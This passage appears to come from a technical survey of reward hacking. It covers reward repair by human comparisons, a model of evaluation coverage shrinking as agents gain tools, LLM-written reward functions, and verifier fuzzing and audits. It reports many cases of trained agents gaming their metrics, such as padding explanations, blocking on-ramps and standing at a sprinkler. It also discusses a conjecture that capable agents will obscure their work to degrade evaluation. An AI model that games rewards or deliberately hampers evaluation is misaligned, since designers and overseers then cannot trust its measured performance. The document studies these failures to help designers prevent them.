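A similar bound for reward functions has a one-line proof. If a metric is never wrong by more than e per step, a policy's score over h steps is wrong by at most eh, so the policy that maximizes the metric earns at most 2eh less true reward than the best policy. This bound is loose for metrics with the loopholes that worry designers, because the metric is wrong by a lot in those places, which makes e large.

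### Repairing a reward function by comparison

Everything so far treats the metric as finished. In practice a designer can train a system, look at what it does, and change the metric. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of this process with a method named Preference-Based Reward Repair. The designer supplies a reward function and a *reference policy*, which can be an older system or a crude set of rules. The method then repeats four steps:

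1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Record runs of this policy and runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run is better, for many pairs with one run from each.
4. Learn a correction g from all the answers so far, and use the designer's original reward function plus g in the next round.

A run that loses a comparison could lose because it scores too high or because its rival scores too low, and the answers alone don't settle which. The method prefers the first explanation. It chooses g to minimize

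L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual penalty for failing to predict the person's answers. L⁺ penalizes any correction to runs that the original reward function ranked correctly. For pairs that function ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalizes corrections to the better run, so the method mostly changes the worse one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as evidence accumulates, which lets the method also raise scores if the person's answers support that.

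In an example with four options, A to D, D is the best. The designer's reward function ranks A first and D second, and the reference policy always picks C, which is better than A. In the first round the person compares A with C and prefers C, so the method lowers A's score and the next policy picks D. This takes one comparison, whereas randomly chosen comparisons among n options would take n/2 on average to expose A. But if B were the best option and the designer had scored it low, the method would miss it. The person would next compare D with C and prefer D, and because the reward function already ranks D above C, the repair would stop without anyone having tried B.

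The paper's main guarantee is that *regret*, the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one over T rounds, grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on the average shortfall per round by a factor of about ten. The proof assumes that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features, and that people's choices between runs follow a standard statistical model, in which they pick the better run more reliably when the difference is bigger. The proof covers only a variant of the method that sometimes deliberately explores other policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the bound on three small, randomly generated problems with six states each. They left deliberate exploration out of their main experiments because it is intractable in complex tasks.

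For the version without it, which they used in the main experiments, they prove only that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward function is then unhackable in Skalse's sense, but only on the set of those two policies, so the result doesn't rule out loopholes involving other policies. The proof also assumes judgements without errors, which the experiments didn't have.

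The experimental results are nevertheless strong. The four tasks all come with a reward function known to invite exploits:

- In a pandemic simulation, the reward function ignores the political cost of lockdowns, and the trained policy keeps strict lockdowns in place when few people are infected.
- In a simulation of a diabetic patient, it counts the cost of treatment, and the policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health.
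- On a simulated motorway, it pays for average speed, so self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep other cars out.
- In a small grid world, an agent should water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes them all look watered.

After two rounds of repair, the method did better than every rival in three of the four tasks and tied with the best rival in the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat every rival and beat its own reference policy in all four tasks. In a check with nine independent runs per method, no rival was significantly ahead at any point after the first round of comparisons. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialized one made little difference.

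One rival method ignored the designer's reward function and learned a new one from comparisons alone. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, which favored runs that visited more tomatoes, the learned function rewarded the agent for every moment it spent on a tomato square. The agent went to one tomato and stayed there. The true reward is given only for the first visit, so the learned function had a new loophole even though the judgements behind it were sound.

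### The judge has to see what happened

In all of these experiments, a program gave answers computed from the true reward function in place of people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that expert judgements would have been prohibitively expensive. The pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons per round, which would take an expert about 104 hours at one minute each.

A bigger problem than cost is that the method needs somebody who can tell a good run from a bad one, even when the metric scores the bad run highly. The researchers tested less reliable answers in the tomato world. A little extra noise did no harm, but doubling the noise made the results worse. Doubling it turns a judge who is right 90% of the time on a given pair into one who is right 75% of the time. This noise is at least random, so more comparisons will average it out.

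A judge who is fooled the same way every time is more dangerous, and this could happen in the tomato world. The simulated judge knows which tomatoes are wet, but a person watching through the agent's camera would see a garden full of watered tomatoes whenever the agent stood at the sprinkler, and would prefer that run. The original reward function also scores that run higher. Because the metric and the judge would agree, L⁺ would keep the correction near zero and the loophole would remain.

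Preference-Based Reward Repair therefore addresses part of Christiano's forecast. It makes loopholes much easier to close where people can still recognize a failure when they see one, even if they couldn't have predicted it or written a rule against it, as is true of a lot of real work. It doesn't help in cases like the thirty-year school plan, where the comparisons would be guesses. The method also needs a reasonable reward function to start from. When the researchers gave it a random one in the tomato world, it never got close to the best performance.

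### Closing loopholes by the class, and optimizing less

The opening calculation is most pessimistic if each loophole needs its own patch. Suppose the 100 loopholes fall into ten classes of ten, and one patch closes a whole class with probability 0.99. The chance of closing everything rises from 37% to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The expected number of open loopholes is still one, but the failures now come in groups of ten. This helps the designer because a single open loophole is enough for the optimizer.

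Some patches do work like this. When the developer in the *Beam Model Technical Report* moved grading to an environment the system couldn't reach, the change blocked many ways of tampering at once, including ones nobody had thought of. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also argue that most known examples of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some behaviours, and that correcting a few of these rewards may be enough. But describing these examples in the same way doesn't provide a single patch for all of them, because the method can lower the score of an over-rewarded behaviour only after it has encountered that behaviour or something close to it. Tests for coding tasks are also hard to write in bulk, because each has to fit its task, although researchers have tried sharing patches across tasks in experiments where weaker models repair verifiers against stronger attackers.

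A designer can also lower q by optimizing less. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the available policies or controlling the optimization, unless developers give up optimizing reward functions altogether. A common way to do it is to subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy, so that training maximizes

J₂(π) − β · F(π, π_ref)

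where F measures how different the two policies are and β sets the strength of the penalty. This can work well for language models, which often start from a decent reference policy. With a poor one, a large β keeps the system mediocre and a small β lets it exploit the metric. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave this approach an unfair advantage by using the true reward to choose F and β, and it still did worse than repair.

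Stopping training early is cruder but sometimes necessary. In the diabetes task, the repaired reward function worked for about as much training as the repair had used, but the results got worse with much more. In the pandemic and motorway tasks, longer training did no damage. Nobody could have known which result to expect without the true reward to check against, and the researchers advise keeping to the amount of training used during the repair.

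*Quantilizers*, which Skalse and colleagues mention as an alternative, put a calculable limit on the risk of exploits. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options that an ordinary process would produce, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one ordinary option in a million is a disastrous exploit, then even if every exploit lands in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is at most 1 in 10,000. A full optimizer choosing the best of a hundred million options would almost certainly pick one of the hundred or so exploits among them. But a quantilizer that makes 10,000 such choices a day could still pick an exploit daily.

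All these limits prevent real improvements along with false ones. A developer training a single model can accept that loss, because it controls the only optimizer working on the metric. When many firms compete under one metric, accepting it is much harder, as Clarke's account of competition suggests, because the firm that holds back least will get the best score.

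## Wang and Huang's model of evaluation falling behind as agents gain tools

Wang and Huang's (2026) preprint, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, models how the number of loopholes grows with an AI system's abilities. An AI *agent* acts through tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account, and can combine each tool with the others. In their model, the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while the designer's budget for measuring them grows more slowly.

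The model has five axioms:

1. Good work has more than one quality. A program can be correct, fast and readable.
2. The evaluation measures fewer qualities than the work has.
3. The agent responds to what the evaluation rewards.
4. The agent's resources are limited, so effort it spends on one quality isn't available for another.
5. Each tool adds at least one quality (did the agent use it correctly?), and a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another (did the agent pass the right output from one tool to the other?).

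### How the agent divides its effort

Let wᵢ be the value the designer places on quality i, and rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with these *effective weights*:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured quality

λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's true objective. At λ = 0 the agent would do what the designer wants regardless of the metric.

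Proposition 1 is that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, and that the work is worth less as a result. (If the designer would put no effort into an unmeasured quality, neither does the agent.) The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each quality to the designer's, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. If an unmeasured quality received more effort than the designer would give it, every measured quality would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

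Suppose a coding agent has 100 hours to divide between correctness, which the evaluation measures, and readability, which it doesn't. Both have a true value of 1, correctness has an evaluation weight of 1, and each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The designer would choose 50 hours for each, for a total quality of about 14.1. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 hours on correctness and 20 on readability, for a total of about 13.4. With λ at 0.1, it spends about 55 and 45. The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved a similar result in 1991 about employees who neglect tasks that are hard to measure.

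Proposition 1 is less general than Wang and Huang claim. They say it holds for any evaluation that reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, and they count a single judge's score for an agent's whole run as one measured quality. But the designer's true objective in the model, the sum of each wᵢ times its quality, is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would do exactly what the designer wants. The proof works only because Wang and Huang, in defining the effective weights, assume that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. Nobody has a score that matches the true objective perfectly, but a judge who uses the finished program will react to many qualities that nobody listed.

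Wang and Huang also define a *distortion index*, the agent's effective weight on a quality divided by the designer's. They suggest computing it before deployment, using the reward model's gradients and experts' estimates of what each quality is worth. For example, if human raters can't tell a pleasing but wrong answer from a correct but unwelcome one, the reward model will overvalue user satisfaction, and the index will predict that the agent will flatter users.

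Wang and Huang claim that a measured quality with an index above 1 receives too much effort, but this isn't always true, because qualities compete for the same budget. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation weights them 2, 10 and 0. The first has an index of 1.5, but with the same square-root returns as before, it gets about 7% of the effort instead of a third.

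Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a distortion index with a different formula, based on how well a set of test cases covers each quality. Nadaf proposes testing the index by leaving one quality out of an evaluation, training a system against that evaluation, and checking whether the omitted quality gets worse. Nadaf hasn't run this experiment, so we don't know how well the index predicts anything.

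### Why coverage falls

With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If a share α of them interact, the number of qualities is

N(T) ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

Let C(T) be the evaluation budget and c the least it costs to measure one quality. The designer can then measure at most C(T)/c qualities, so *coverage*, the share of qualities that the evaluation measures, is at most

2C(T) / [αcT(T − 1)]

The denominator grows with the square of T. If the budget grows more slowly than that, coverage tends to zero, which is the main part of Proposition 2.

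Suppose half of all pairs interact (α = 0.5) and the budget pays for three measured qualities per tool:

| Tools | Qualities, at least | Measured | Coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 30 | 92% |
| 20 | 115 | 60 | 52% |
| 50 | 662.5 | 150 | 23% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 300 | 12% |

The 11th tool adds six qualities and the 101st adds 51, but each brings only enough money to measure three more.

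To keep coverage at 92% with 100 tools, the designer would have to measure about 2,377 qualities, 79 times as many as with 10 tools. A budget ten times as large covers this only if the cost of measuring each quality falls about eightfold. Shah's argument for optimism applies here, since AI might make measuring cheaper as fast as it makes agents more complicated. Wang and Huang's proof treats this cost, c, as a constant. If c changes, coverage depends on the budget divided by the current cost. A budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools is then enough to maintain coverage, as long as the cost roughly halves each time the number of tools doubles.

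Wang and Huang think evaluation budgets typically grow slowly. Connecting each new tool takes a developer about the same small effort, but testing it with every existing tool takes more effort each time. They add that evaluation gets only a fraction of development spending, and that this spending doesn't grow with the square of the number of tools. But they give no figures on actual budgets, and their argument assumes that every pair of tools needs separate testing.

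### Does every quality cost the same to measure?

Software testers have found a way around part of this problem. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a program that generates tests covering every pair of a system's settings. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of settings, because each test tries many pairs at once. A hundred on/off switches form 4,950 pairs, but ten well-chosen tests can try every combination of positions for every pair. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker) describes newer methods that make it practical to cover larger combinations.

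These methods reduce the number of tests, but someone still has to judge the results. That is easy if the failure is a crash. But if an agent emails the right file to the wrong colleague, the evaluation catches the mistake only when somebody has worked out who should have received it.

An AI judge could do some of this work, but giving it more instructions doesn't necessarily increase coverage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of adjustments to one judge. Changing the content of its scoring instructions in four of those rounds brought no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order of its output. This is a single experiment, but it shows how a designer could add criteria with almost no effort yet measure nothing new.

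Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more pessimistic about costs. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. Their conclusion that verification stays expensive follows partly from how they define it. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a software test, they count it as execution, so verification covers only the work that still needs people. The formula is more useful for showing that costs will be hardest to reduce where feedback takes years, as with the school plan.

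*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the best evidence that the effort needed to evaluate each quality can fall. Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as agents on tasks with several steps. Randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying individual steps, making the grading stricter and restricting access to files together cut the share of runs with a detected exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on how often the agents succeeded. These changes didn't require a separate check for every pair of tools. However, Thaman expects diminishing returns unless designers keep improving the defences as models improve.

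### Do all qualities matter equally?

Coverage gives every quality equal weight. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of qualities depends on how an analyst divides up "quality", and say this doesn't matter as long as some qualities remain unmeasured. That is true of Proposition 1 but not of coverage. In the example with 100 tools, an analyst could cut coverage from 12% to 6% by splitting every unmeasured quality in two, without any change in the agent's work.

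A sensible designer would measure the most valuable qualities first. If the 300 measured qualities carry 90% of the value, the evaluation misses 88% of the qualities but only 10% of the value. Failures in ordinary software are similarly concentrated. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, a single input value caused roughly 40% of failures and a pair of values another 30%. Agents' tools may behave differently, and a designer can't prioritize a danger nobody has thought of, like the bomb in Wentworth's fusion example.

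Effort on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this overlap reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the unmeasured qualities follow the measured ones perfectly.

The assumption that a fixed share of pairs interact is stronger than it looks. With α at 0.5, a new tool has to interact with half of all existing tools, however many there are. If each tool interacts with only four others, 100 tools have 200 interacting pairs and 300 qualities in total, exactly as many as the budget in the example covers. Wang and Huang rule out the case where no tools interact, arguing that combining tools would then be pointless, but they don't consider the case where each tool interacts with only a few others. Engineers often design software in separate modules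 to limit such interactions.

### Does less coverage mean more distortion?

According to the last part of Proposition 2, an agent with enough tools will have more distortion than any system with a given level of coverage. This holds only if distortion rises as coverage falls. Wang and Huang cite Proposition 1 as the reason it does, but Proposition 1 compares the agent's choices with the designer's only at a single level of coverage.

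The claim can in fact be false. Suppose all qualities have a true value of 1, effort has the same square-root returns as before, and λ is 0.5. The table shows how much of the achievable value is lost under two ways of setting the evaluation's weights:

| Coverage | Loss if every measured quality has a weight of 2 | Loss if a fixed total weight is divided among measured qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
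| 25% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 12% | 11.4% | 40.6% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 80.3% |

(The fixed total equals the number of qualities, so at 25% coverage each measured quality has a weight of 4.)

In the middle column, the loss shrinks again when coverage gets very low. If the evaluation measures only one of 100 qualities, the agent puts too much effort into that one but divides the rest of its effort evenly among the other 99, as the designer would. In the right-hand column, the evaluation puts more weight on the few qualities it measures as coverage falls, and the loss keeps growing.

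The right-hand column is probably closer to training that rewards an agent only for a test score, but the proposition needs this as an explicit assumption. The distortion index does not support the claim either, because its value for an unmeasured quality is 1 − λ at any level of coverage.

Wang and Huang predict that if developers give the same model more tools, its work should get worse on qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and they suggest testing this. Nobody appears to have done so yet. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites their result as part of the theory of reward hacking but doesn't test it.

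Thaman's experiment comes closest, but it kept the tools fixed. Exploits generally became more common as agents had to complete longer chains of steps, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step was also the first graded by criteria the agent couldn't check, so length alone may not explain the rise. Exploit rates also differed widely between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model, at 0.6% and 13.9% of runs with the same tools and tasks. The model with the higher rate was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their later training differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a designer may gain as much from lowering λ as from measuring more qualities.

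### A conjecture about agents that degrade their evaluation

So far the model has assumed that the agent doesn't interfere with the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will also spend resources making its work harder to evaluate, for instance by producing output too complex for the evaluator to assess accurately. They call this the *Campbell regime*, unlike the *Goodhart regime*, in which the agent only shifts effort towards what the evaluation measures.

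Wang and Huang expect the change to come at a threshold, because honest work has diminishing returns. In the square-root example with a single quality, the hundredth hour of work adds about 0.05 and the ten-thousandth about 0.005. If an hour spent obscuring the work always gained the agent 0.02, it would work honestly for the first 625 hours and then switch to obscuring. Its goals would not change. Wang and Huang offer this as an economic account of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

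Wang and Huang also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent may produce work worth less to the designer. Neither conjecture has a complete proof, and they say that testing them requires sufficiently capable systems. An agent might also gain less from obscuring its work as it becomes more capable, in which case there might be no threshold, or several. If the conjectures are right, a designer who adds measures may still lose coverage, because the agent can obscure its work faster than the designer can improve the evaluation.

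## Language models that write reward functions and test them before training

In Wang and Huang's model, evaluation falls behind because measuring continues to take a lot of resources, so it matters how much of a designer's work a language model can take over. Writing reward functions is an obvious candidate. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Their system, also called Eureka, uses the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to do the trial and error. That model is long outdated, but later systems still copy the procedure.

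### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka works with simulated robots. For each task, people supply the simulator, a short description such as "to open the cabinet door", and a task score F, which measures how well a trained robot does. Eureka looks for the reward function R that makes

F(A(R))

as high as possible, where A(R) is the behaviour that results from training on R. Training directly on F often fails because F may be 0 until the robot first succeeds, and the robot then gets no hint of which attempts came closer. A good reward function also gives credit for the steps on the way.

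The search has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes, such as positions and speeds. It doesn't see any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains a robot on each working reward function and computes F.
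4. It takes the reward function with the highest F and summarizes the training in text, listing F and the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions. Its instructions include rules of thumb, for example that if part of the reward hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

For each task, Eureka runs five separate searches of five rounds each, generating up to 400 reward functions. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the value of F instead of the full summaries, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

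### The comparison with human experts

The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks had also written reward functions for them. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since it corresponds to 24 tasks, the same number on which Eureka did at least as well as the experts. To calculate the 52%, they capped each task's result at three times the expert reward's advantage over training directly on F. Without the cap, a few tasks would have dominated the average. On the cabinet task, for example, one of Eureka's rewards reached almost 12 times that advantage.

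Eureka had one advantage over the experts, because it chose its rewards by F, which also decided the comparison, whereas the experts may have cared about things that F leaves out. The experts had an advantage too, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the training algorithm's settings to suit the experts' rewards, and Eureka had to use the same settings.

One task shows both what GPT-4 could do and what it was not asked to do. Two robot hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other, with small balls standing in for the water. The experts' reward function led to success in 11% of attempts, and Ma and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 as a starting point. Let d be the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle. Let k be the total distance of the right hand's five fingertips from the kettle's handle, and b the same for the left hand and the bucket.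 The experts' reward was

1 + u − k − b

where u is 0.5 − 2d if k and b are both below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 changed this to

5u − 3(1 − e^(−0.1k)) − 2(1 − e^(−0.1b))

with u equal to 1 − 2d under the same condition. The success rate rose to 91%.

The formulas suggest an explanation. In the experts' version, u is negative whenever d exceeds 0.25, so a robot that takes hold of both handles while the spout is still far away earns less than one that keeps a hand slightly too far off. In the training log, the left hand's total distance averaged 0.88, just outside the 0.7 limit, which fits this explanation. GPT-4's version keeps u positive until d reaches 0.5 and gives u much more weight. GPT-4 cited the small values of u and the near-zero success rate as its reasons for the change, so it may have closed the loophole without recognizing it.

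F, the score used to judge both rewards, is cruder than either of them. It counts an attempt as a success if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. It doesn't count the balls, so a robot that held an empty kettle against the bucket would also succeed. Eureka can't detect this, because F is its only evidence about what people want. Eureka automates the search for a reward function, but whoever writes F still decides what counts as success. The search itself optimizes F over 400 candidates per task, so it will favour any reward function that happens to exploit a gap in F.

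Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and they tried replacing it with a person's comments. The task was to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and F measures forward speed. The first robot moved in squat jumps. After the person complained, GPT-4 rewarded alternating legs, and the next robot waddled like a duck with its torso close to the ground. The third hopped on one foot. In response to the hopping, GPT-4 wrote a version that dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. A large majority of 20 people preferred the final, slightly slower gait to that of Eureka's best robot. Each comment addressed something that speed doesn't measure, and each depended on a person watching the robot.

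### A successor that writes its own score

Several later systems still need either a score designed by people or human feedback during the search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that aims to remove this requirement. A language model reads a description of the robot and its task, proposes a way to measure success, and turns it into code. LEARN-Opt does this three times and selects the best reward function by a vote among the three resulting scorers.

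Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They then judged the final reward functions by measures they had defined themselves:

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka: best run / average run | LEARN-Opt: best run / average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
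| Hover near a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Four-legged running (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid running (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Open a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default reward on four of the five tasks, though some of the margins could be due to chance. Its average run was worse than the default on all five, as was Eureka's. A designer who runs either system once should therefore expect a worse reward function than the default. To benefit, the designer has to run the system many times and pick the best result, and in this comparison that choice relied on human-made measures.

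The human-made measures also helped during the search. When Cardenoso and Caarls let LEARN-Opt use them in place of its own, the average speed of the four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the average hovering distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The effect was small on the cabinet and humanoid tasks, and the pole-balancing average got worse. Asking the model to invent more measures didn't make up for the missing human-made ones. As the number of measures per scorer grew, the reward function that LEARN-Opt ranked best was less often the one that ranked best on the human-made measures.

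This is weak evidence about Eureka at its best, because the original used a much larger model and twice as many candidates per round. The tasks also favor LEARN-Opt, because a description like "run forward as fast as possible" almost states what to measure. Deriving a measure from "pour the water" is harder, as the kettle task's human-written score shows. Cardenoso and Caarls expect their method to help most with ill-defined tasks, but none of the five tasks they tested is ill-defined.

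### Feeding a verifier wrong answers on purpose

Designers can also test a reward before training a model on it. *Fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to a verifier, using answers known to be wrong as the inputs.

Ray wrote verifiers for arithmetic, short Python programs, and *tool calls*, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as send an email. Ray wrote a strict version of each verifier and a version with typical mistakes. For example, the faulty arithmetic verifier treated the first number in a solution as its answer. If the correct answer was 42, it would pass a solution that mentioned 42 first and then concluded 41. A script altered answers in ways that should make them fail, and Ray compared the two versions' results.

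Averaged over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. That result is weaker evidence for tool calls and programs, because the test set contained no correct answers for them, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored the same.

The comparison is more useful when a designer adds the fixes one at a time. A tool-call verifier that checked only for the required fields accepted 87.4% of the wrong requests. Checking the tool's name lowered this to 74.8%, and checking the values in the fields halved it to 37.4%. Three more checks, for unexpected fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text, reduced it to zero. A designer with time for only one fix can use these results to choose it, although each fix's effect depends on which others are already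 in place.

Ray also tested how easily an optimizer would find the faults. A simple learning algorithm that chose among fixed answer templates reached a reward of 0.972 on the faulty arithmetic verifier, but the strict version accepted only 16.9% of its answers. When the algorithm was trained against the strict verifier, reward and correctness were both 0.906. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, finding an exploit took at most two attempts.

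Real verifiers gave less clear results. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer asked for. Another open-source program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many inputs a verifier could parse along with how many wrong ones it accepted.

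### A verifier for agents that send messages

Many tasks have no single correct answer to alter. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated smartphone apps. The agent can search without limit, but a verifier compares every change the agent makes, such as adding a calendar entry or sending a message, with a list of required actions that people prepared. The verifier matches fixed items like contact numbers exactly and uses a language model only for flexible items like the wording of a message. It also checks that each action happened in an acceptable order and on time.

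The verifier's weak point is its check on wording, because a model judges the agent's text and the agent can learn to write whatever that model accepts. Froger and colleagues therefore added safeguards against hacking to this check.

They tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. It matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. A language model judging whole runs alone matched the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. If that judge were used in training on similar runs, almost half of its rewards would go to failures. Most of the improvement probably comes from leaving so little for the model to decide, which required human annotators to work out the correct actions for 800 original scenarios. The figures also come from a fixed set of runs, whereas an agent trained against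 the verifier would search for the cases it gets wrong.

### An audit checked against the true objective

A designer may know that a verifier makes mistakes without knowing how those mistakes will affect a model in training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with a task whose true objective can be calculated exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. A model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a computer can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are.

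The true score combines the share of cited features that matter (P) with the share of a smallest sufficient set that the model cited (R):

2PR / (P + R)

Small penalties apply for long answers and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then spoiled this score in seven ways that resemble common practice. One spoiled verifier rewards *sufficiency*, meaning that the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision. Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets a true score of 1. One that cites eight features, including those three, has a P of 3/8 and a true score of about 0.55, but the spoiled verifier gives it the full reward because its features are still sufficient.

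Before training, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests and used them to measure each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half an error). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier and tracked the true score, which started at 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error before training | True score after training |
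|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| The true score, but without telling some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. That verifier's score was 0.940 by the end, so a designer who watched only this number would have thought the training had succeeded. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less harm. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward. Because the training method relies on differences in reward between attempts, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

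Selection error alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues also needed to know whether the verifier tended to score explanations too high or too low, and they had to run a short pilot to see how often attempts received equal rewards. With all three, they could predict which kind of failure would occur but not how bad it would be. Sufficiency training lowered the true score compared with exact training in all ten repetitions with different models and settings, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the drop varied, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation did not establish why.

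### Do naturally occurring errors change what a model learns?

Rajan's audits showed that public coding tasks accept many wrong solutions, but did not show whether training on such tasks makes a model worse. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, after preregistering the main hypotheses and thresholds.

Zhang trained two copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. The reward for one copy came from the original tests, about three per task, and the reward for the other came from about a hundred automatically generated tests per task, which catch many more errors. Everything else was the same. Zhang repeated the comparison five times, with 400 training steps each time.

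The extra tests made almost no difference to ability. On tasks not used in training, the model trained on them scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the model trained without them. The upper end of the estimate was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance that a difference of up to 1.5 points was too small to matter. Experiments with two other families of small models led to the same conclusion.

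The original tests were flawed, so their quality does not explain this result. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and in the main experiment they rewarded 2,821 solutions that the extra tests rejected. Zhang audited all of these solutions and confirmed real errors in 47.57%. The rest were unconfirmed, partly because the extra tests also have faults. A designer who switched to the stricter tests would therefore have withheld the reward from some valid solutions.

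Training was undamaged, probably because the model didn't learn to exploit the tests. Wrong solutions earned rewards at about the same rate throughout training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no general trick to learn. By contrast, the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues observed is a single habit that earns rewards on every task. This suggests designers should worry less about how many wrong answers a verifier accepts than about whether the same behaviour gets them accepted. In arithmetic experiments that Zhang cites, Egashira and colleagues similarly found that the damage from false passes depended on their pattern rather than their overall rate.

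Zhang's result should not be extended to today's strongest models. Zhang limits the claim to short training of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Rajan found that a stronger attacker exploited far more tasks under the same tests.

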